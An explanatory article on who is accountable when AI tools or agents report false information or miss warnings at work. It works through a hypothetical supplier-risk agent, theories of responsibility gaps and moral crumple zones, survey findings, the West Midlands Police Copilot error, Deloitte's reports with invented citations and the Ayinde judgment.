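# Accountability when an AI agent gives wrong information or misses a warning at work

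## Who can be held to account for what an AI agent reports

Accountability for AI agents at work concerns who must explain and answer for the result when an agent gives someone wrong information, or leaves out something important, and the person acts on it. An AI agent is software built on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that carries out multi-step tasks, such as searching a company's files and reporting on them, with little step-by-step instruction. An AI assistant, by contrast, answers single requests. Agents already do jobs such as knowledge search and document summaries at 83% of organisations, according to *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a press release from the professional services firm EY on a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EY counts these as lower-risk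 internal tasks, a label that fits summarising better than it fits the decisions people then base on the summaries.

An agent can fail the person who reads its report by stating something untrue that the person then relies on (a false report), or by leaving out or not flagging something the person needed to know (a missed warning).

### The supplier example

A hypothetical manufacturer has 140 suppliers. Every Monday an AI agent reads the supplier files (credit reports, delivery records, letters, official notices) and sends the procurement manager a one-page summary of risks. In the first week, the agent reports that a castings supplier has defaulted on a bank loan, although none of the files mention a default. The manager cancels an order and buys the castings elsewhere at a higher price. In the second week, an insolvency notice for a packaging supplier arrives in the files, but the agent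 leaves it out of the summary. The manager approves an advance payment to that supplier, and the manufacturer loses the money.

Asking who is "responsible" for these losses mixes up three questions. Responsibility, in the strict sense, is the duty to do or check a particular thing, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as a board or a regulator. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. These can fall on different parties. A junior analyst may have the job of checking the summary, the head of procurement may have to explain the lost payment to the board without having read the summary, and the company may owe the castings supplier damages for the cancelled order.

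The agent can hold none of these duties, because nobody can dismiss it, fine it or make it explain itself with consequences for it. An article on AIhub traces part of the confusion to the word "autonomy". Kant used it to mean the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, which is the basis of moral responsibility. Engineers use it to mean that a system runs without real-time human direction. An agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense while every duty remains with people and companies.

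IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025) lists the vendor, the buyer, the IT team and the end-users as the parties to any AI deployment. A reporting agent needs a finer list than that, because the person who sets it up, the person who checks its output and the person who acts on it may be three different employees. (In a small firm they may all be the same one.)

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
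|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that built the model or the agent product | How often the product invents or drops facts in tests; nothing about these suppliers | The model, links from each claim to its source, a log of files the agent did not open |
| Deployer: the manufacturer | How the agent performs on old files where the right answer is known | Whether to use the agent for this job, and how much staff time goes into checking |
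| Process owner: the named person in charge of the supplier-risk process | That advance payments depend on the summary | Adding a separate route for insolvency notices that does not pass through the agent |
| Employee who ran the agent | The instructions and the folders connected to it | The wording of the instructions, the folders, a second run |
| Reviewer: the person who checks the summary before use | What the summary contains, and the source of each claim on request | Holding the summary back |
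| Decision-maker: the procurement manager | The size of the payment, and perhaps the supplier's reputation | Telephoning the supplier before acting |

People in different rows of the table could have dealt with each week's error. Anyone at the bottom could easily have stopped the invented default by asking to see the document behind it, but they could have done little about the missing insolvency notice. Those higher up could have done something about the notice when they chose the folders, the log and the alternative route, weeks or months before it arrived.

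Consultants tend to divide the duties by department. Nathan Olson, a senior manager at the advisory firm Baker Tilly, told IT Brew that the business owner, or the team that wanted the tool, is accountable for the outputs and their review, while IT is responsible for safe use and data protection, and legal and risk teams for compliance. Under that division, procurement is accountable for both supplier errors. This seems right for the invented default, but less obviously right for the missing notice if the agent never had permission to open the folder containing it, because IT usually sets access rights without procurement being able to see them.

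### Why a missed warning is harder to notice

A reviewer can check a false statement in an agent's report. If the weekly summary makes twelve statements, she can open twelve files. An omission is harder to find because it leaves no statement to check. She has to look through material the summary doesn't mention, which means repeating the work the company bought the agent to avoid. Suppose each of the 140 suppliers generates ten new documents a week, and one of those 1,400 documents is the insolvency notice. Even if the reviewer opens 70 of them at random, her chance of finding the notice is only 5%.

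The procurement manager also can't tell from the summary why it doesn't mention the packaging supplier. There may have been nothing to report, or the agent may have never opened the folder, used search terms that missed the notice, or read the notice and dropped it while shortening the text.

People may complain about wrong information they receive, but nobody complains about a warning that was never sent. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays two cases from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. Walter has a product to sell and does not name the companies, so the cases are illustrations at best. At a large US retailer, a mistake in an AI tool's instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, and customers sent in thousands of service requests. At a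 consumer electronics company, a prompt error listed a flagship device at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. Customers reacted to both errors, and the castings supplier in week one would react too, once it lost its order.

Counts of AI errors can only include problems that somebody noticed. In the EY survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent issue or near miss in the past twelve months. The survey did not measure severity, and the figure includes wrong actions that staff blocked in time. It leaves out missed warnings that have not yet caused a visible loss, and there is no good way to estimate how many of those there are.

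The two failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If the process owner requires one line for every supplier, the week-two summary has to include something like "packaging supplier: no adverse notices", which is a false report that a reviewer can check against one folder. A summary headed "all supplier risks this week" arguably makes the same false claim, but nobody thinks to test it. Some missed warnings therefore result from the report's format, which a person chose.

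### Automation bias

Researchers who study automated systems call the human side of these failures automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on its silence, without enough checking. *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes the two errors this bias produces. An error of commission is acting on flawed advice, as when the procurement manager cancels the castings order. An error of omission is failing to act because the system missed something, as when he lets the advance payment through.

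These are the person's errors and should be kept separate from the agent's. Following a wrong summary is automation bias only if the person had some reason or opportunity to check it and did not. The manager was misinformed if he had no other source on the packaging supplier, but if he trusted the clean summary over the insolvency administrator's letter in his own inbox, that is a clear case of automation bias.

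Training helps less than one might hope. RAND cites a study of clinical decision support (software that advises doctors) in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions lowered the bias. This supports holding reviewers to account, but it has limits in the supplier case. A reviewer who knows she will have to answer for the summary will probably check its twelve statements more carefully but still not open the other 1,388 documents.

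Better agents may make the problem worse. Wharton Human-AI Research's *As AI Takes On More Work, Which Skills Matter Most?* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. For example, someone who has checked fifty weekly summaries and found them all correct may see little point in checking the next one. How a company talks about its agents may also matter. In an experiment reported in SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), differences across the full sample were small, but managers whose firms already treated AI as an employee monitored its work 16% less.

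### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Philosophers and social scientists have two opposed worries about where blame goes after an automated system fails. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out one of them in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. Most people accept that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. If an ordinary machine works as designed, its operator is responsible for how he used it, and if it does not, its maker is responsible for the defect. Matthias argued that a machine that learns is different, because its maker did not write the rules it ends up following, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict them. It can therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which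 he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The supplier example partly supports this argument, because nobody could have predicted that the agent would invent a default for that castings supplier in that week. But everybody involved could have known that language models sometimes invent things, and the manufacturer chose to use one anyway. People can be held responsible for that choice and for the checks that went with it. A defender of Matthias would answer that this only makes people responsible for careless deployment. Even if the developer tested well, the manufacturer ran a proper trial and the reviewer did her job, some false statements will still get through, and there may be nobody to blame for those. How often this happens in practice seems to be an open question, and with a tool this new it is hard to find a failure in which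 everyone took reasonable care.

A gap in responsibility also need not be a gap in liability. RAND accepts that blaming any individual becomes nearly impossible, and concludes that the organisation that deployed the system becomes the main target of lawsuits, possibly for damage it could neither predict nor control. (How far a developer shares that exposure depends on product liability law and on its contracts.)

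The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she observed that after accidents in highly automated systems, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the mistakes of operators and pilots and gave less weight to the systems that had shaped what they could see and do.

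RAND's example of a gap looks more like a crumple zone. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle after its automated system failed to identify her and brake. People argued over whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault, and the case ended five years later when the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, not purely a scapegoat, because she had neglected her duty. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers, and Uber had set up a job in which a person watches a machine that nearly always works.

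Both worries can be correct about the same event. In week two of the supplier example, perhaps nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame for the missing notice, but the company may still blame the reviewer because her initials are on the summary. Matthias and Elish differ on what to do next. Someone worried about gaps will want to make a named person responsible for every agent, while someone worried about crumple zones will object if that person lacks matching control.

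### How business leaders divide the blame

In a 2026 survey, business leaders disagreed about who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe led the annual survey, *The Adaptive Advantage*, now in its fourth year, for Wharton Human-AI Research and the market research firm GBK Collective (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*). Entrepreneur reports that, of more than 1,000 respondents, about a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about the same proportion were unsure.

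The figures suggest that most managers had a view on who should be held responsible, but their views conflicted. Only about one in ten were unsure. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, summarises this slightly differently, as managers finding it unclear who should be held responsible. Managers disagreed within limits, though, as roughly three-quarters put the blame somewhere inside the company that uses the agent and only a tenth put it on the vendor. The reported answers do not include the process owner or the executive who approved the agent.

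The percentages call for caution because they are rounded and the press accounts paraphrase the question instead of quoting it. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese newspaper relaying Bloomberg's story, the question was who should bear responsibility if a chatbot makes a significant error. The newspaper describes the employee as the person who deployed the AI, while Entrepreneur describes the employee as the person using it. In the supplier example, the person who deployed the agent could be the analyst who set it up, and the person using it could be the manager who reads its summary. A respondent who picked the risk team might have meant that it should have caught the error, or that it should explain the error to the board. Which respondents the figures cover is also a bit uncertain. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026)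 counts 1,416 US respondents in total, including entry- and mid-level employees, so the blame figures appear to cover only the leaders among them. The reported results also don't separate false reports from missed warnings, and the same people might well have answered differently about each.

According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the decision to a person, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. So most of these companies rely on a person to approve the work or make the final decision. That is a sensible defence against a default the AI has invented, but it does little when an insolvency notice never reaches that person.

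Korst told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who would be responsible, the most common reply was that they had never thought about it. The usual advice is to name someone beforehand. RAND recommends a documented human owner for each AI system, rather than a committee. Emma Wiles, the Boston University researcher who led the experiment on managers, says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that every agent should have a human owner who will be held responsible if it does something wrong. Naming an owner would certainly reduce the disagreement found in the survey. Whether it would be fair depends on what access and authority the owner has. An owner of the supplier summary who can neither see which files the agent opened nor delay an advance payment while somebody checks the insolvency register would be blamed for what happened in week two without having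 been able to prevent it.

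## West Midlands Police: an invented football match in an intelligence briefing

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, recommended banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The force's written case for the ban mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The false reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), the police watchdog, has since told five people, from a staff member up to the former chief constable, that it is investigating their conduct.

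Copilot was answering a search request, so it worked here as an AI assistant rather than an agent. But the failure resembles the invented loan default in the supplier example, because in both cases anyone who asked for the source could have exposed the error.

### From a search to the safety group

Craig Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, traced the error in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the result by email the same day and noted it in his plan. (In large British police operations, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander turns it into a plan.) On 17 September the intelligence manager told the first gold meeting about the invented match. Five weeks later the force included it in a document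 for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the city council convenes to advise on safety at sports grounds.

By then the SAG had banned the fans. It heard from the police in person on 7 and 16 October, and at the second meeting it decided that Maccabi should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, it arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the force for a written report that the group would use to reconsider the ban. That report included the West Ham match. The ban stayed, and Maccabi played without away fans.

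So the SAG first decided on the ban eight days before it received the invented match in writing. For *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed recordings of both October briefings. He found the first broadly accurate and the second free of the errors that later appeared in the written report. The IOPC describes the 24 October briefing as having underpinned the ban, but it can only have underpinned the group's second consideration of the ban. The error may still have influenced the force earlier. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend, and the match had been in the silver plan since September.

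### How much the AI error contributed

The invented match probably mattered little by itself. The sentence that Cooke quotes from the briefing gives the opponent, competition and date of Maccabi's latest match in the UK and mentions no trouble there, although Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the match as evidence of a pattern of concern about Maccabi's fans. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the force's view of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 tipped it towards a ban.

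Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, seven of them about Amsterdam. The report put the Dutch deployment at 5,000 officers. The force's own records put it at about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. The commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The report also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person who went into the water, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report's claim of "serious assaults" on Muslim taxi drivers was based on a single report of an assault on one driver.

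AI supplied more of the eight errors than just the West Ham match, but nobody outside the inquiries can say how many more. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also started as a Copilot query, though it did not identify which ones. Some AI-sourced material was already in a letter that the gold commander sent to the SAG's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption", which would make at least that error a human one.

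The errors about Amsterdam all made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous, and the use of Copilot doesn't explain that either. Cooke attributed it to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits a view one already holds, and the committee agreed. The force had also received intelligence in early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, yet its evidence to the SAG concentrated on the risk from the visitors. AI played no part in this missed warning. The force also failed to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban, and an officer disposed of his handwritten notes of the key meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email.

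An accurate briefing might have led to a different decision. Cooke and the committee both accepted that the match was high-risk. The UK Football Policing Unit reviewed the force's work at Guildford's request. Hello Rayo's *Decision to ban Israel fans from Aston Villa fixture 'not politically-influenced'* reports that the unit's review of 21 October called a reduced number of away fans the "least-worst" option, with keeping the ban, subject to talks with the government, as an alternative. A ban was therefore not absurd on the facts, but a milder restriction was also possible, and the false claims made it harder to argue for.

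### The watchdog's notices of August 2026

The IOPC opened its investigation on 19 January 2026, the same day that the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, referred Guildford to it. The force had already referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI tools, The New Arab reported. Investigators reviewed more than 600 pieces of evidence, and on 26 August the IOPC announced that it had served notices on five people, naming only Guildford. Three face investigation for possible gross misconduct, a breach serious enough to justify dismissal, and two for possible misconduct.

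| Person | Possible breach | What the IOPC is investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member who researched and compiled intelligence | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches, then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings |
| Senior officer with a lead role in compiling the briefing | Gross misconduct | Did not ensure it was accurate; may have misrepresented some information, so that it lacked impartiality; may have mishandled sensitive intelligence |
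| Senior officer with oversight of the briefing | Misconduct | Oversight of the document; lack of balance in references to Maccabi supporters |
| Senior officer overseeing the operation | Misconduct | Not diligent enough, including in engaging with local Jewish communities; lack of impartiality in communications |
| Guildford, then chief constable | Gross misconduct | May have failed to ensure due diligence and the highest level of scrutiny of an influential document |

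These are allegations, and the IOPC will decide at the end of its investigation whether anyone has a case to answer. It stresses that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have announced an outcome.

Only the staff member's entry mentions AI. The other four people face questions about ordinary police duties, and those questions would have been the same if the West Ham match had come from a fan website or a colleague's bad memory. This seems right, because an officer who signs off a briefing vouches for its contents, wherever they came from.

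### What each person could have checked

The staff member could have checked the West Ham match in a few minutes, since clubs' past results are public. They were also the only person who must have known that the information came from Copilot, and they could have marked it as unverified. The second half of the allegation, that they did nothing afterwards, is harder to judge. Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing it. If the staff member never saw the draft either, they probably couldn't have taken the match out. The staff member seems to be the intelligence manager in Guildford's letter, though the IOPC has not confirmed this. If so, they had an earlier chance to look up the match, before they presented it to a room of commanders on 17 September.

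The error probably also became more believable as people repeated it. By October it was seven weeks old and written into a police plan, and senior people had already heard it in a meeting. Guildford did not say in his letter whether the original email named Copilot as the source. If it did not, the people who repeated the match were trusting a colleague, so their mistake was not automation bias.

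This gives the officer who led the compilation a partial excuse for the West Ham match, but a much weaker one for the claims about Amsterdam. The force had already reviewed the official Dutch reports, which contradicted the claim about the river and several others. Checking seven claims against a few documents would have taken perhaps a day and required no knowledge of AI. The force had only about a week between the first decision and the written report, but the SAG's chair had asked for information robust enough for the group to rely on, and the force had dedicated intelligence staff whose job was to validate such material.

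The chief constable and the officers just below him could have asked whether the intelligence staff had validated the report, and an honest answer would have been no, or not all of it. Nobody could reasonably expect them to look up old football fixtures themselves. Cooke found that the most senior level of the force had approved the report. Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* records that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was asked in the Commons who had signed off the decision, and replied that the final decision on the force's recommendation was the chief constable's. By 23 October the ban was already a national controversy. Cooke also criticised the force for not declaring a critical incident, a formal step that should have brought closer scrutiny and more involvement from the commissioner. The allegation against Guildford is fair if it means that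 he should have made sure somebody had checked an exceptional document, but not if it means that he had to verify every line himself.

### Whether the spread of duties is fair

The notices mostly avoid the pattern Elish described, in which the nearest operator gets the blame. The force's own referral over AI covered two people. The watchdog's investigation includes both the person who ran the search and the person who led the force, and it treats the allegations against them as equally serious.

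The possible consequences are less equal, because a staff member who is still employed could be dismissed, but Guildford has already left. The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement* reported that he was expected to receive his full pension, and *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reported that he left with almost £60,000.

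The notices also leave out whoever was in charge of AI tools at the force. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Yet in March 2026 the new head of the force confirmed that officers' use of Copilot was still under temporary suspension, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). It makes little sense to suspend something that nobody was allowed to do, so some use had probably been permitted or at least tolerated. If staff could open Copilot at work without clear rules on checking its answers, part of the failure belongs to whoever should have written those rules. (Neither Cooke nor the committee blames Microsoft, whose position would depend partly on the disclaimers that vendors attach to such tools.)

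The IOPC investigates the police, so its notices cannot cover the SAG or the council. Mahmood explained in a statement carried by Westminster Brief that the council formally made the decision on the advice of the SAG, which acted on the force's recommendation. Foster relied on this when he told MPs that the SAG was accountable for the ban and that it was not a police decision. Cooke thought the police pressed their case so strongly that the SAG's members had little or no option but to accept it. The committee thought the members should have pushed back, because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record and because the SAG accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

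The committee has the better argument on Amsterdam. A council official could have read the Dutch reports, or at least asked the police for them. However, an advisory group that has to re-investigate police intelligence is doing the force's job, and the committee itself concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge evidence in politically charged cases. It suggested that the government consider a route for escalating such cases. In its reply, summarised in the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government committed to exploring stronger guidance for these groups. In September 2026 the inspectorate went further and called for a government review of public safety arrangements at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

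### The false account given to MPs

Guildford twice gave the Home Affairs Committee a wrong explanation. On 1 December 2025 he attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told MPs "We do not use AI" and blamed a Google search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot.

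Guildford says he discovered this on 9 January. He corrected the record in a letter to the committee on 12 January. In the letter, as quoted by The Spectator Australia, he wrote that he had "been advised" that the source was a Google search, and that his belief was "honestly held". Two days later Cooke's findings came out and Mahmood announced that she had lost confidence in him. Foster had the power to dismiss him but did not. Guildford retired on 16 January, complaining of a "political and media frenzy".

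The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it with these statements, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had first asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee found that he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". This criticism is easier to support than the allegation about the briefing, because MPs had pointed to the exact sentence in doubt, and he only needed someone to ask the few people who had researched the fixture what they had used.

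Foster, the commissioner, was best placed to make Guildford explain himself, but the committee judged that Foster appeared to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. It is less clear who gave Guildford the wrong answer. Somebody had presumably briefed him, because he told MPs at the second hearing that he had "a note" on the use of AI and that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. In January the IOPC was waiting for the committee's findings on the evidence given to MPs, and promised to act on any indication of misconduct. None of the allegations it published in August concerns that evidence, and nobody has yet had to explain in public how the Google story reached the chief constable.

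## Consultants and lawyers who signed work containing AI errors

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review an IT system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte cited books and articles that do not exist and attributed words to a federal judge that she never wrote.

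Anyone could have checked these false statements, as they could the football match in the West Midlands police briefing. But here a client had paid a professional firm to vouch for its work, much as people pay lawyers to vouch for court filings. English and American judges have also dealt with invented sources, and they have been much clearer than Deloitte's clients about who is responsible for them.

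### What Deloitte got wrong

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's 237-page report and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He first noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. On 22 August 2025, a journalist sent questions to Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released the emails. The journalist listed two non-existent books by Crawford, an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Deloitte had cited Carney's article to support a point about modular software design, but the article is about the conditions attached to welfare payments.

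Five days later, the journalist raised another error, according to further emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte had quoted a judgment in the case of Deanna Amato, who challenged a debt raised under "robodebt", an earlier automated welfare scheme. Deloitte attributed the quotation to "Justice Davis" and cited paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. This error was more serious than citing a made-up book because Deloitte's job was to check whether a welfare system followed the law, and it misstated the law to the government.

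Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has published. At the end of the review, the team used two AI assistants, ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house tool MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The client had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code, on a system that the department controlled.

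Three days before Deloitte delivered the report, a department official sent it twelve corrections to the footnotes and page numbers. Nine were about broken links, so somebody had evidently clicked through the references, but that would not expose an invented book cited without a link. After the story came out, officials checked the references one by one and marked several "Unable to find", including a 2018 overview of the penalty system attributed to one of the department's predecessors. They could have done this in June, but a client that buys independent assurance can reasonably expect the firm to have opened its own sources.

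### The refund and the disclosure

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee because of the report's quality and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The instalment was A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total fee. The finance department told senators in October 2025 that Deloitte had paid, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

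Deloitte's revised report, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed a use of AI, but not the one that led to the false references. In the passage quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Deloitte describes a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that the department licensed and hosted, which was the approved tool for the computer code. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out that the revised report mentioned only that tool, although Deloitte had told the finance department about ChatGPT and MyAssist a month earlier. Someone who read only the revised report would probably attribute the false references to the wrong tool.

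Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations both maintain that the corrections left the findings unchanged. This is plausible for findings based on the computer code and interviews. Rudge doubts it for claims that relied on references, because Deloitte replaced single invented sources with as many as eight real ones, which suggests to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. Deloitte's explanation gives him some support. The firm wrote that its team had given the AI tool a complete list of sources, and if so, there should have been one real work behind each false entry. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections on 3 February 2026, even though Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review before the first round.

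Deloitte also struggled to explain the errors. It first told the department that they were limited to footnotes and the reference list, which the Amato quotation disproved. It then told the finance department that its client knew AI was the cause, but withdrew this claim on 12 September after a deputy secretary at the employment department replied that nobody had told her department. In the 2 September letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless staff did some checking but less than the firm required.

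The partner responsible for the work was leaving the firm by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story that did not name the partner. The head of the employment department believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but did not know how many. The finance department was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers, which could lead to further repayments.

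### New contract terms, and a repeat in Western Australia

The Department of Finance made the change to contracts. It runs the panel of approved consultants through which Deloitte won the work. Under its new templates, each agency must choose whether to allow AI. If an agency allows it, the consultant must say which systems it will use and how, use only those the agency approves, check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

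These terms would have made it easier to hold Deloitte to account, because using ChatGPT for the citations would have been a clear breach of contract. They might not have prevented the errors, since Deloitte already required its staff to compare AI output with the source material, and repeating that duty in a contract doesn't ensure that they do it. The records may be the most useful part, because a client could ask which footnotes involved an AI tool and check those first.

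Disclosure did not prevent a similar failure in Western Australia. The state paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. The study contained invented references and some badly wrong totals, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises a Guardian report. In one scenario, the study added costs of A$514 million and A$145 million to get A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the errors in the sums. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the state was seeking a refund by late October 2026. The state has since suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from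 WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. A suspension is a heavier penalty than losing one instalment, and may do more to persuade the firm to pay for checking.

In Canada, Deloitte wrote a C$1.6 million health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador with at least four false citations. Some attached real researchers' names to studies that do not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the regulator decided it could not investigate because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and not Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm. The plan carried only the name "Deloitte" until the small print on its last page. The province has since changed its policy on disclosing AI in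 public procurement.

### The High Court in Ayinde

English lawyers cannot avoid responsibility in this way, because their duty is personal. The main authority is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), a joint judgment on two unrelated cases. In the first, Frederick Ayinde took his local council to court over housing, and his barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers couldn't find them, the law centre acting for Ayinde dismissed the problem as cosmetic. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

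The legal commentator Dominic Regan wrote in *The insider* (2025) that there was no accepted explanation for where the five false cases came from, though he, like everyone else, suspected AI. The barrister denied using it. The judge still ruled against her, because putting false cases before a court was improper wherever she had found them.

In the second case, the false citations came from the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing a bank for tens of millions of pounds. He had done legal research with the help of AI, and his solicitor filed it without checking. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research.

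The court reasoned that because AI tools can give confident but false answers, a lawyer who uses one for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research. The judges compared this to using the work of a trainee or the results of an internet search, where the lawyer who puts the material forward has always been responsible for it. On this view, AI creates no new problem of responsibility, because a lawyer who fails to check its output breaches an existing duty.

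The judges also addressed leaders in the profession who had not worked on the documents. Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance on AI, but the court thought guidance alone was not enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported that heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands their duties. In future cases, the court will ask whether they did.

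The court referred both lawyers to their regulators but did not begin proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt, because she had either cited false cases deliberately or used AI and denied it. But she was very junior, and there were unanswered questions about the people who had trained her and given her the work. The judges were in effect worried about what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and they responded by looking further up the hierarchy while still holding the barrister responsible.

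### The American rules, and a firm that had a policy

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed for a client. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Failing to make that inquiry is a breach, though an honest mistake is not automatically one.

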